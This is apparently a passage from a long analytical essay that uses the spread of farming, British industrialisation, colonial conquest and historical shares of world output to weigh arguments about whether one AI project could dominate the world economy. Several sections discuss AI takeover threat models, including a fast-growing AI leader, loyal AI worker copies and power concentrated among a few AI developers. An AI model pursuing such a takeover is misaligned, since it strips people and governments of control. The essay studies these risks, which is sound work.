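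The ancient sample shows that foragers and farmers lived in the same region for centuries, and that displacement was still incomplete when Europeans arrived. It can't provide an average for the region, because only two of the 28 skeletons come from Iron Age sites, where one would expect to find farmers. The 79% is not a regional average either, since the Khoe-San are now a small minority there.

| Region | Who became the farmers | What happened to local forager ancestry |
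|---|---|---|
| Central Anatolia and North China | Mainly local foragers | The farmers inherited it |
| Most of Europe | Mainly people from elsewhere | 0% to 30% survived |
| Rhine-Meuse wetlands | Local foragers, joined by women from farming groups | About 50% survived until around 2500 BCE |
| Southern Africa | Mainly people from elsewhere | About 79% survives in the least mixed Khoe-San people, and much less in most others |

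Adopting a new way of getting food did not always protect a population from being replaced. Sirak, Delgado and colleagues (2026) found in *Subsistence transition preceded population turnover in the eastern Colombian Andes* that people there changed how they got food before newcomers largely replaced them.

### A technique without an owner

Who gained from farming depends on whether we mean where it arose, whose descendants spread it, or who controlled the result. Farming arose in around ten regions. In most of Europe, the descendants of earlier farmers replaced most of the people who did not farm. Nobody controlled the result. Farming took about 120 generations to cross Europe, in villages that had no common ruler, and the first states appeared thousands of years after the first farms. When farming peoples arrived in Europe, they were nearly three doublings ahead of its foragers, but thousands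 of villages shared that lead.

Hanson is therefore right that farming did not lead to a takeover by a single group. But most foragers still lost their land to farming villages. Many competing AI projects could be just as hard on people who own none of them.

A technique can also spread without the descendants of its inventors. LaPolice and colleagues found that if 1,000 farmers had converted more than three foragers a year instead of one, the original farmers would have contributed less than half of the ancestry across most of the simulated region. At five or more a year, their ancestry would hardly have spread beyond where they started, even though farming would still have spread mainly through migration and births.

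A few farming families enter new territory, some foragers take up farming with them, and the mixed community grows quickly because there is plenty of land. Its children, including those of the former foragers, move on to the next valley, where more foragers join. After enough valleys, the people at the frontier are mostly descended from foragers.

Reich thinks something like this may have produced the Neanderthals. He proposes that a population related to modern humans spread into Europe between 250,000 and 400,000 years ago with the Levallois toolmaking technique, and absorbed so many local people that its descendants had about 95% local ancestry. He tested the idea by simulating Europe as a grid of 400 cells, each of which could support 20 locals or 40 newcomers. The newcomers' way of life replaced the locals' everywhere, but in many runs most of the newcomers' genes disappeared. The simulation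 shows only that this could have happened.

A small difference in how often people join the leaders can decide whether the leaders' own descendants inherit most of the gains. Europe's early farmers replaced most of the foragers because few foragers joined them. If a few more foragers had joined each year, farming would have spread at almost the same speed, and Hanson could have cited it as a good example of shared gains.

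### Were farming's gains more equal?

Surviving ancestry supports Hanson's ranking. Neanderthals contributed about 2% of the ancestry of the people who replaced them, while European foragers contributed about 20%. Foragers in several other regions became farmers themselves, so more groups shared in the gains.

Tsoupas and colleagues compare the two replacements in a single model. They estimate that about 5% of contacts between foragers and farmers brought forager genes into the farming population, which they put at about 15 times the rate between Neanderthals and modern humans. But their best estimates for the two rates, 4.9% and 0.6%, give a ratio closer to eight. The rate for farmers is also very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.2% to 18%. The low end of that range is below the estimate for Neanderthals, so this comparison adds little to the simpler evidence of 20% against 2%.

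Shares of ancestry can also make a group's losses look larger than they were, because the total population was growing. Suppose a valley supports 100 foragers, and some centuries later 2,000 farmers live there with 20% forager ancestry. The foragers' share has fallen from 100% to 20%, but 20% of 2,000 people's ancestry is equivalent to the full ancestry of 400 people, four times the original number of foragers.

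The result depends on how many more people the new way of life could support. LaPolice and colleagues assumed that farmers could live 20 times as densely as foragers, while Tsoupas and colleagues assumed a population only three to seven times as large. For modern humans and Neanderthals, Tsoupas and colleagues assumed a ratio between two and ten.

| Original population of 100 | Later population | Surviving ancestry | Equivalent number of people |
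|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | 200 to 1,000 | 2% | 4 to 20 |
| European foragers, lower ratios | 300 to 700 | 20% | 60 to 140 |
| European foragers, higher ratio | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |

By this measure, Neanderthals lost at least 80% of what they had, while European foragers roughly kept theirs or gained. This is probably the best case for Hanson's claim, although the population ratios are assumed, not measured. The foragers' result is also an average of very unequal outcomes. A few who joined farming communities had a great many descendants, and many others probably had none. Having more descendants didn't mean living better, since early farmers often had poorer diets and more disease than foragers.

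The difference between the two cases is less clearly part of a trend. Neanderthals and modern humans had been separate for more than 500,000 years, and natural selection removed much of the DNA that passed between them. Foragers and farmers belonged to the same species and could have healthy children together. That could explain much of the gap between 2% and 20%, without any improvement in information sharing or increase in trade. If so, we can learn little from the gap about what would happen between groups that already belong to one species, as the British farmers and the Bell Beaker users did.

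## Who gained from the Industrial Revolution

Britain industrialised first, in a world where rival states could buy, copy or steal one another's machines. Economists have estimated each country's output for this period, so we can measure how far Britain pulled ahead instead of inferring it from skeletons.

### Britain's share of the world

The economist Angus Maddison estimated national incomes for times when nobody recorded them. The shares below come from his table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* and count the United Kingdom without its colonies.

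| Share of world output | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Rest of Western Europe | 16.8% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| Asia, including Japan | 65.3% | 61.8% | 59.2% | 38.3% | 24.6% |

Britain's share of world output was about 9% in 1870, its highest in any year in the table. The British Empire as a whole produced about 24% of world output that year, but India accounted for half of the empire's output.

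The shares for 1500 and 1700 are rough. Maddison's later book *The World Economy* (2003) describes population as the most comprehensive evidence for the centuries before 1820, so these shares mostly show where people lived. The later shares are more informative. They also cover the period that matters most, because the world economy as a whole began to speed up only after 1820, according to *The Maddison Project* (2024), an announcement from GGDC, the Dutch research centre that now maintains Maddison's data.

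Britain's share of manufacturing rose much further. The economic historian Paul Bairoch made the standard estimates, and *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* reproduces them.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| Rest of Europe | 21.3% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 38.4% | 43.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
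| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| South Asia | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

By 1913 Britain had 14% of world industrial production and Germany nearly 18%, according to a table published by Fordham University.

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold in 130 years, while its share of total world output only tripled between 1700 and 1870. One reason is that most of the world's output was still food and services. Another is that Asian workshops were making less. The textbook *A History of Western Society* includes Bairoch's index of manufacturing per head, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100. India's figure fell from 7 in 1750 to 1 in 1900, and China's from 8 to 3. A first mover can gain a large share of a new industry and still have a small share of the world economy, though Britain's share of even manufacturing stayed below a quarter.

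### What the eightfold rise counts

Davidson argued that a leader in AI might reach more than half of world output, citing an eightfold rise in Britain's share. According to a footnote in the Forethought paper, that share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. This period starts more than 250 years before the Industrial Revolution. By 1700, before anyone had built a practical piston steam engine, Britain's share was already two and a half times its 1500 level.

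Maddison's table has no figures for 1750 or 1760. If Britain's share of world output grew at a steady rate between 1700 and 1820, it was about 3.9% in 1760, a common date for the start of the Industrial Revolution. The next table shows how much the choice of starting date matters. It gives the rise in the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's, up to the peak in 1870, and then applies the same rise to the United States, starting from 25% of world output.

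| Starting date | Britain's rise relative to everyone else | In doublings | American share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 8.7 times | 3.1 | 74% |
| 1700 | 3.4 times | 1.8 | 53% |
| 1760 | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 45% |

A gain in relative output as large as Britain's would take the United States well past the 50% that Davidson's argument requires if Britain's gain is counted from 1500, but not if it is counted from 1760. Davidson can still say that AI might change relative output more than steam did, but then the British case gives his argument little support.

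### A long lead in years, a short one in doublings

Bairoch's index also gives a rough measure of Britain's head start. Britain reached 25 in 1830 and Germany reached it in 1880, so by this measure Germany was 50 years behind. The table below makes the same comparison for four countries, assuming steady change between the years for which Bairoch has figures.

| Years behind Britain in manufacturing per head | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
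|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 28 | 36 | 46 | 31 |
| United States | 43 | 40 | 36 | Ahead |
| France | 47 | 48 | 59 | 57 |
| Germany | 68 | 50 | 49 | 35 |

A typical lead over the closest followers was therefore around 40 years. Britain's total output doubled about every 34 years between 1820 and 1870, so 40 years comes to 1.2 doublings. That is close to the 1.3 doublings that Britain gained on the rest of the world after 1760. The match is partly luck, since the rest of the world was growing too and Britain had grown more slowly before 1820, but it suggests that dividing a head start by a doubling time gives a roughly correct estimate of how much the leader gains on others.

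Britain gained little from its long lead because it grew slowly by modern standards. The economic historian Broadberry estimates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that British income per head grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, up from 0.13% a year over the previous six centuries. At 0.48% a year, income takes about 145 years to double. Broadberry thinks Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy rarely shrank.

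An AI leader whose output doubled every year would gain 1.3 doublings in 16 months if no one else grew. So Britain's failure to take over the world with a 40-year lead is weak evidence of what another leader could do with a lead of two or three years in a much faster economy.

### Was Western Europe the winner?

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argues that Britain gained little on its neighbours during the period, while Western Europe gained a good deal on everyone else. He took the idea from a trade model by the economists Gregory Clark, Kevin O'Rourke and Alan Taylor, which Overcoming Bias' *Britain Was Too Small* quotes at length. British income per person rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s. In the model, it would have risen by 5% if a victorious France had cut Britain off from European, African and Asian markets and materials. Losing the Americas alone would also have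 made little difference in the model, because Britain could have bought cotton, sugar, corn and timber elsewhere.

The model is good evidence that Britain could not have industrialised so successfully alone. It does not show that Western Europe made the transition as a unit, because the substitute trading partners were in Eastern Europe, the Near East and South Asia. Britain could also depend on other regions without sharing the gains equally with them. The same economists stress that British military power helped to keep those markets open.

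Maddison's figures contradict the first half of Hanson's claim. Britain produced 13% of Western Europe's output in 1700 and 27% in 1870. The two halves can be compared directly:

| Change since 1700 | By 1870 | By 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's output relative to the rest of Western Europe | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |
| The rest of Western Europe's output relative to Asia | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |

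Until 1870 Britain was pulling away from its neighbours faster than they were pulling away from Asia. Hanson's description fits 1913 better, and it fits manufacturing per head best. Britain manufactured 1.25 times as much per person as Germany in 1750, more than four times as much in 1860, and 1.35 times as much in 1913. Britain, the first mover, gained a lot on its neighbours and then lost most of that advantage within about 50 years. Its larger share of total output lasted longer, partly because its population had grown quickly.

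The biggest gains were outside Western Europe. Between 1700 and 1913, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand went from 0.2% of world output to almost 22%. They adopted European techniques, but they also received millions of migrants and took an enormous amount of land from the people already living there. Their combined share with Western Europe rose from 23% to 55%, while Asia's fell from 62% to 25%.

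That is a majority of the world economy, but it was divided among a dozen or more governments, and several of the largest went to war with one another in 1914. If one government had controlled it all, Hanson's opponents would have a precedent for a single AI project taking over the world. Asia's loss was also mostly relative. Its total output grew by about 60% between 1820 and 1913, although China's fell for the first 50 of those years.

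### The laws against copying

Britain tried to keep its lead. A law of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign industries, and workers who ignored an official order to come home could forfeit their property in Britain. In 1750 Parliament raised the penalty for recruiters to £500 for each worker, a very large sum at the time. From 1774 it banned the export of tools and machines for making cotton and linen, and later laws extended the ban to other industries.

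Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and textile machinery from being exported, but neither ban worked well. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. By 1784 a German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, had secretly obtained the details of Arkwright's methods and opened a mill near Düsseldorf that used them. Samuel Slater, who had trained in the mill of one of Arkwright's partners, memorised the designs and left for America in 1789 posing as a farm labourer. He was spinning cotton by machine in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills from 1810 to 1812 and had a working power loom in Massachusetts by 1814.

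Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824. It began to license some machinery exports the next year and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. British engineering firms had lobbied for the change because they wanted foreign customers, while many textile manufacturers wanted to keep the machines in Britain. Davidson expects a similar conflict over selling AI abroad.

Leaks of Britain's industrial secrets shortened its lead much less than one might expect. Brügelmann copied Arkwright's spinning machinery within 15 years, but Germany's manufacturing output per head in 1860 was only at the level Britain had reached in the early 1790s. One determined person could copy a machine in a few years, but for the whole economy to catch up, Germany needed railways, coal mines, engineering firms and many trained workers. Secret techniques were a small part of Britain's advantage, so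 guarding them better would probably have extended its lead by only a few years.

### When the followers caught up

When a follower caught up with Britain depends on the measure. The United States had almost exactly the same total output as Britain in 1870, and overtook it in manufacturing in the early 1890s and in manufacturing per head around 1910. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, labour productivity was already 50% higher in American industry than in British industry in 1870, and twice as high by the First World War.

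Germany had passed Britain in total output by 1913, but not in manufacturing per head. Broadberry attributes much of how Germany and America overtook Britain to workers leaving farming later than in Britain, where that shift was largely complete. Belgium, the second country to industrialise, was still about 30 years behind Britain in 1913.

Japan started much later. After 1868 its government set out to industrialise, and by then anyone could buy British machinery. The large Osaka cotton mill that opened in 1883 used spinning machines from Lancashire. Fifty years later Japan exported more cotton cloth than Britain. Japan's total output did not pass Britain's until some time between 1950 and 1973.

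Britain kept its lead for about a century, then lost it to countries with more land and people. This gives some support to Hanson's view. Britain lost its lead because those countries kept growing after they had acquired the new industrial techniques, and nothing Britain did with its advantage stopped them. A leader that expected to be overtaken and could easily prevent it might act differently.

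### How long new techniques take to arrive

Most countries waited much longer than Belgium or Germany. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated the lag between each technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies arrived sooner. In later estimates by Comin and Martí Mestieri, the average lag was about 120 years for steamships and about 15 for personal computers.

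The lags have also shortened relative to the time world output takes to double, which matters more for Hanson's argument. Output doubled about every 47 years between 1820 and 1913, so a lag of 120 years was about two and a half doublings. A lag of 15 years is less than one doubling at the early 21st-century pace. Hanson assumed that a first mover's advantage lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time. By this rough measure the fraction has fallen by about two-thirds, which favors his conclusion more than a fixed fraction would.

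But a technique can arrive in a country without many people using it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich countries do, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. A country with one telephone exchange counts as having adopted the telephone, but it gets only a small part of the benefit. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the growth in the income gap to slow arrival in the 19th century and to low use in the 20th.

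Britain's income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay about growth after AI. Industry eventually spread to poorer countries. Bénétrix and co-authors find that it grew fastest there between 1950 and 1973, and that less industrialised countries tended to catch up between 1920 and 1990. Both periods began at least 150 years after Arkwright's patent. Industry spread fast enough to stop Britain from taking over the world, but far too slowly for most people alive in the 19th century to benefit much.

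### What the inventors kept

No inventor or firm came close to dominating even the British economy. In 1779 Samuel Crompton invented the spinning mule, which made fine, strong cotton thread. He never patented it, and manufacturers who had promised to pay for the details gave him about £60. By 1811 British mills had more than four million mule spindles. Parliament granted him £5,000 in 1812.

Crompton was unusually unlucky, but William Nordhaus found in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in general keep very little of the gains from their innovations. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make something, the more of the savings it keeps, the less its price falls and the more its profit rises. Nordhaus therefore estimated the share innovators keep from data on productivity, prices and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He concluded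 that they at first keep about 7% of the gains, and that these extra profits shrink by about 20% a year as others imitate or improve on the innovation. Over the whole life of an innovation, they keep about 2.2%.

A simple formula shows how the two estimates combine. Let a be the share that innovators keep at first, d the rate at which it shrinks, and r the rate at which we discount future gains. If the benefit to society lasts indefinitely, then

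share kept = a · r / (r + d)

With a = 7%, d = 20% and r = 9%, the innovator keeps 2.2% of the gains. If nobody ever imitated the innovation, d would be zero and the innovator would keep 7%. So a firm can't get a large share through secrecy alone. The firm would also have to keep far more of the gains from the beginning.

If a company caused all the growth in a future economy a hundred times as large as ours and kept 2.2% of the gains, its income would be about twice today's world output but only about a fiftieth of the new total. The 2.2% figure is some of the best evidence for Hanson's view at the scale of a single project, but it comes from firms whose customers could often choose the old product or a rival's. An AI company that was the only supplier of most mental work might be able to charge much more, and one that used its AI itself instead of selling it would not have to share the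 savings through lower prices.

### Rule over the unindustrialised

Britain's small share of output doesn't by itself rule out a takeover, because output doesn't measure political control. Daniel Headrick reports in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and more than 84% in 1914. These figures include former colonies such as the United States. The rise coincided with steamships that could travel up rivers, quinine against malaria, and guns that fired faster and further than those of most opponents.

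Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, although China's economy was much larger. Maddison estimated that China's output was more than six times Britain's in 1820 and nearly twice Britain's in 1870. Britain won partly because it had armed steamships. It took Hong Kong and forced China to open ports to trade, and the treaties that followed held Chinese tariffs down to about 5%. A lead of one or two doublings in industry was enough for Britain to impose its terms on the world's largest economy on matters that Britain cared about.

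Industrialisation explains only part of European conquest. Spain conquered Mexico and Peru in the 16th century, and the East India Company took control of Bengal after 1757, when Britain had hardly any factories. Some unindustrialised states also resisted conquest. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896 with rifles it had bought or been given, and Japan avoided colonisation and then took colonies of its own. Less industrialised states could sometimes protect themselves by buying weapons from the industrial powers, as long as several of those powers were competing to sell them.

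Colonial rule could also slow the spread of industry. India's government answered to London and did little to protect Indian weavers from British cloth. Industry in poorer countries grew fastest after 1950, when many of them had become independent and put up tariffs, but so much else changed at the same time that independence can't explain all of that growth.

Hosting factories gave a country little protection, because the gains depend on who owns the machines and who can tax or seize them. In the comments on the Forethought paper, Kokotajlo answered Davidson's example of robots built in Germany by pointing out that European colonisers built plenty of factories, mines and railways on African, American and Indian soil. Investors in Britain owned most of the early Indian railways, and the colonial government guaranteed them a return of about 5% a year, with Indian taxpayers covering any shortfall.

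The colonial record is a bad precedent for takeover by one project, because the winners were several states that blocked one another. Britain could dictate terms to China but not to France, Russia or the United States. It made little difference to the people these states ruled, however, that no one power had won everything. European governments agreed on rules for dividing up Africa at a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, with no African ruler present.

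### Carvalho's comparison

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. He presents this outcome as unlikely and describes how it might happen.

Governments eager for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy firms in energy, logistics and other industries, until a large part of the world economy belongs to a few organisations in the United States and China that work closely with the security services. These organisations can then punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which would disrupt it much as a national strike would. Meanwhile, because of AI and robots, those in charge no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built welfare states and public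 schools largely because they faced the threat of revolution, and that elites would have reason to undo these reforms once they no longer depended on everyone else. People might also stop learning skills in which AI surpasses them, which would make them even less productive.

His scenario differs from both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's. He thinks growth might never take off, and that output could even shrink. A small elite in two countries gains power, but no AI escapes control. This fits Hanson's forecast that no single venture takes over, but it would be about as bad for most people as the outcome Hanson argues against.

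One weakness of the comparison is that colonised peoples met weapons, diseases and settlers from outside, whereas most people threatened in Carvalho's scenario are citizens of the leading countries, with votes and legal rights. But the differences between colonies support his point about dependence. Colonisers who wanted labour, as in most of India, taxed and exploited people but had a reason to keep them alive and working. In Australia and much of North America, settlers mainly wanted land, and they drove the inhabitants off it or killed them.

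## The largest shares of world output ever held by a state or a company

Britain without its empire never produced more than about 9% of world output, but some larger states have produced far more. In the usual estimates, China under the Qing dynasty produced the largest share, about a third in 1820. No state has clearly produced half, and the largest companies have produced well under 1%.

### How economists estimate old shares

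To estimate output since 1820, economists usually start from a recent year with good statistics and work backwards using each country's estimated growth. Before 1820 they mostly multiply population by a guess at income per person. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, gives China 59 million people in the year 1000 and an income of $450 each, at 1990 prices. That makes $26.6 billion, or 22.7% of his world total. China had 22% of the world's people, and the two shares are close because Maddison thought almost everyone lived near subsistence.

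Maddison had direct evidence for only 6 to 14 countries before 1820, according to the UCLA NAID Center's *Methodology for NAID AI Agent*. The centre fills in years such as 1250 by drawing a straight line between the figures for 1000 and 1500, and warns readers not to treat those points as evidence. Silicon Canals reports that the economist Gregory Clark thinks Maddison put people's incomes too close to subsistence. If some regions were well above it, their shares of world output could be several percentage points higher than Maddison estimated.

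Even 19th-century figures depend heavily on the method. Maddison estimates British income per person in 1820 at $1,706. The economic historian Leandro Prados, who infers past price levels from how prices and exchange rates were related after 1950, gets the equivalent of $1,213. His figure would cut Britain's share of world output in 1820 from 5.2% to 3.8%.

A country's share of world output also depends on the prices used. A haircut in Delhi costs much less than one in New York, so it counts as less output at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity values both haircuts at the same price. The United States now produces about 25% of world output at market exchange rates but only about 15% at purchasing power parity. China's share is about 17% at market rates and almost 20% at purchasing power parity, so which economy is larger depends on the measure. Market rates are better for judging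 what a country can buy abroad, such as chips or oil, while purchasing power parity is better for judging what it can do with its own workers, such as raise an army. Maddison uses purchasing power parity, which gives poor, populous countries larger shares than market rates would.

### The leading states

Most of the ranges in this table are rough calculations from Maddison's figures.

| State | Date | Likely share of world output | Share on generous assumptions |
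|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | 1st and 2nd centuries | 20% to 30% | 36% |
| Song China | Around 1100 | 25% to 35% | 40% |
| Mongol Empire | Around 1280 | 30% to 40% | 44% |
| Qing China | 1820 | 28% to 37% | Just under 50% |
| British Empire | 1870 | 22% to 24% | 28% |
| United States | 1945 | 30% to 35% | 41% |

The Roman Empire's population suggests that it produced 20% to 30% of world output. Historians' estimates run from about 45 million people under Augustus to perhaps 75 million in the second century, out of roughly 230 million in the world. Maddison's tables don't list Rome separately. Their figures for Europe outside the former Soviet Union, Africa, and Asia excluding China, India and Japan add up to 36% of world output in the year 1, but these regions include many places that Rome never ruled.

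Maddison thought Chinese income per person rose from $450 to $600 during the Song dynasty (960–1279), and he put the population at 100 million in 1300. If Song China reached both levels while output in the rest of the world stayed where it was in the year 1000, it would have produced 40% of world output. Including Western Europe's growth, but no other region's, lowers the share to 34%. The Song also lost northern China to invaders in 1127, so after that the state did not control all of China's output.

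The Mongol figure of 44% also includes too much land, since it counts all of China, the former Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and the rest of Asia apart from India and Japan. By the time the Mongols finished conquering Song China in 1279, their empire had split into four khanates that sometimes fought one another, so no single ruler controlled all of that output.

Qing China, with 381 million people in 1820, is the strongest candidate for the largest share. Maddison estimated that it produced 32.9% of world output that year. If Chinese incomes were a fifth lower or higher than he estimated, the share would be 28% or 37%. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that average incomes in China were comparable to those in Western Europe even in the late 18th century, which Maddison found implausible. Even if Chinese incomes had equalled Maddison's Western European average in 1820, China would have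 produced 49.6% of world output, just under half.

Britain, India and the main settler colonies produced 22% of world output in 1870 and 18% in 1913. With smaller colonies included, the British Empire's share in 1870 was 24%, and it would be four points higher if Indian incomes were 50% above the figures used here.

The United States produced about a third of world output in 1945 if its own output was a tenth higher than in 1950 and output elsewhere was 10% to 20% lower. This estimate starts from Maddison's figure of 27.3% for the American share in 1950, because he has no world total for 1945. For the share to have been half, as people often say, output elsewhere would have had to be almost 60% lower than in 1950. The war wrecked Germany and Japan, but Latin America, Africa and India did not suffer a collapse on that scale. The American share would be higher at market exchange rates, and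 the claim of half fits manufacturing better than total output.

Qing China's large share came from its population, which was 37% of the world's people, with slightly below-average incomes. The United States' share came mostly from high incomes. In 1950 it had only 6% of the world's people, but their average income was nearly six times that of everyone else. A country with the same income advantage and 15% of the world's people would have produced half of world output. China had 22% of the world's people in 1950 but was one of the poorest countries.

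No state or company has produced more than half of world output, but this is partly luck, because no country has yet had both a very large population and a very large lead in productivity. An AI project could more easily have both, since it can add workers by adding computers.

### Companies are much smaller than they look

People often compare a company's sales with a country's gross domestic product (GDP). By that method, 51 of the world's 100 largest economies around 2000 were companies. De Grauwe and Camerman (2002), in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*, explain why this is a mistake. A steel company sells wire to a tyre company, which sells tyres to a car company, which sells cars to the public. Adding up all their sales counts the wire three times. GDP counts only value added, which is a company's sales minus what it bought from other companies. This equals the sum of its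 wages, depreciation and profit before tax.

When De Grauwe and Camerman measure companies by value added, only 37 are among the top 100 countries and companies. UNCTAD's *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002), a United Nations press release, lists 29. The counts differ partly because De Grauwe and Camerman lacked full accounts for most companies and assumed that value added was 25% of sales in industry and 35% in services. Their assumption makes Walmart the largest company, with value added of $68 billion. But Walmart was spending over three-quarters of its revenue on the goods it sold, so 35% is too high. UNCTAD ranks Exxon first with $63 billion, about 0.2% of world output in 2000. The 100 largest multinationals together produced 4.3% of world output that year, up from 3.5% in 1990.

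Market value is even more misleading than sales. It reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while GDP measures one year's production. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was worth $5 trillion in late 2025. That was equal to about 4% of annual world output, but the company's value added was a small fraction of that amount.

World output in 2026 is roughly $125 trillion at market prices. Amazon and Walmart, the two largest companies by sales, each sell a little over $700 billion a year, or about 0.6% of world output. The companies with the highest value added probably include Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and the oil company Saudi Aramco, and a reasonable guess is $200 billion to $400 billion each. That is 0.2% to 0.3%, not much more than Exxon's share in 2000.

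Standard Oil was probably smaller by this measure, although it once refined about 90% of American oil. In 1906 it earned around $80 million in profit, when American output was about $30 billion. Adding wages and depreciation might bring its value added to 0.5% of American output. The United States produced a little under a fifth of world output at the time, so Standard Oil's share of the world total was around 0.1%.

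The East India Company's share is harder to measure, because it was a government as well as a business. By 1820 it ruled most of India, either directly or through dependent princes, and had an army of more than 200,000 men. India produced 16% of world output. Even if all of India had paid a tenth of its output to the company in tax, the company's receipts would have been only 1.6% of world output. Measured by the output of the places it ruled, however, its share was far larger than that of any company today.

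The leading AI developers are still tiny by comparison. Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue in the filing it made before selling shares to the public (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That equals 0.013% of a year's world output. OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, or 0.016%. If each company took in $60 billion in 2026, their combined revenue would equal about 0.1% of world output, and their value added would be lower. Google's parent, Alphabet, earns much more, but mostly from advertising.

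Anthropic's filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, which would probably make the company's value added negative under UNCTAD's formula. The formula works badly for a company whose costs come long before its income, so a low share today is weak evidence about its share in a few years.

A developer's country might not gain the most from AI either. *AI's Economic Winners*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, cites a Microsoft report on how widely people used generative AI in late 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, while the United States came 24th. But the ranking is weak evidence about a developer that kept its best systems for itself.

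### What has kept shares down

Large organisations are hard to manage. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as paying someone else to do it. Part of the cost is that instructions are followed less faithfully as they pass down through layers of management. Suppose each manager supervises eight people and each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended. A firm with about 260,000 people at the bottom would need six layers below the top, and the bottom layer would carry out only 53% of what the top intended.

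An AI project might lose less to management problems if its workers were loyal copies of the kind Shulman described. In any case, these problems have not stopped states from growing very large. The Qing emperors ruled more than a third of the world's people by leaving most decisions to local landowners and officials. They could not have directed the whole economy towards one goal, but an AI project might be able to.

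Rivals also combine against the strongest state. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia eventually defeated Napoleon together, but only after more than ten years and several failed alliances. In China, the six main rivals of the state of Qin repeatedly failed to hold an alliance together, and Qin conquered the last of them in 221 BC. A coalition against an AI leader would have to form much faster. If the leader doubled its output every year, its output would grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

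The leader's rivals can still use its dependence on them against it. CFR points out that China needs Nvidia's chips, while Nvidia needs critical minerals from a market China dominates. The US and Chinese governments already use export controls to exploit this dependence. Such controls can work quickly, but they stop working once the leader finds another supplier or learns to make the product itself.

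Antitrust law works slowly. The American government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up four and a half years later, in 1911. A company that doubled in size every year would grow more than twentyfold in that time. Antitrust law also mainly restricts how a company gains or uses a monopoly, so a company can become very large legally. Forethought expects a leading AI company to fight antitrust cases in court, lobby politicians by warning of economic disruption, and try to make the government rely on its services.

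Direct government intervention would be a more serious obstacle. Industrial capacity on the scale an AI company would need could also produce weapons, so the company's government would have a strong reason to step in. Britain's Parliament began to supervise the East India Company in 1773, tightened its control in 1784, and took over the company's territories in 1858 after a major rebellion. The company could not resist, because its charter and much of its military strength depended on Britain.

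The most likely limit on a private AI project's power is its own government. But a government that seizes a project might keep it intact, and the project could still give its new owner a dangerous lead. India, for example, did not become independent when the British government took over from the East India Company. A state project would have no government above it, so its dependence on foreign suppliers would matter more as a limit.

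### Conquest by a few hundred men

Having only a small share of world output may not prevent a group from taking control. In a post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argues that three campaigns in the early 16th century are precedents for takeover by a small group with a modest advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He marched to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor hostage. A Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the capital in 1520. He returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and captured the city. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too.

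Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, captured him in an ambush and gave orders through him, then killed him and governed through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons. India's output in 1500 was about 100 times Portugal's, by Maddison's figures.

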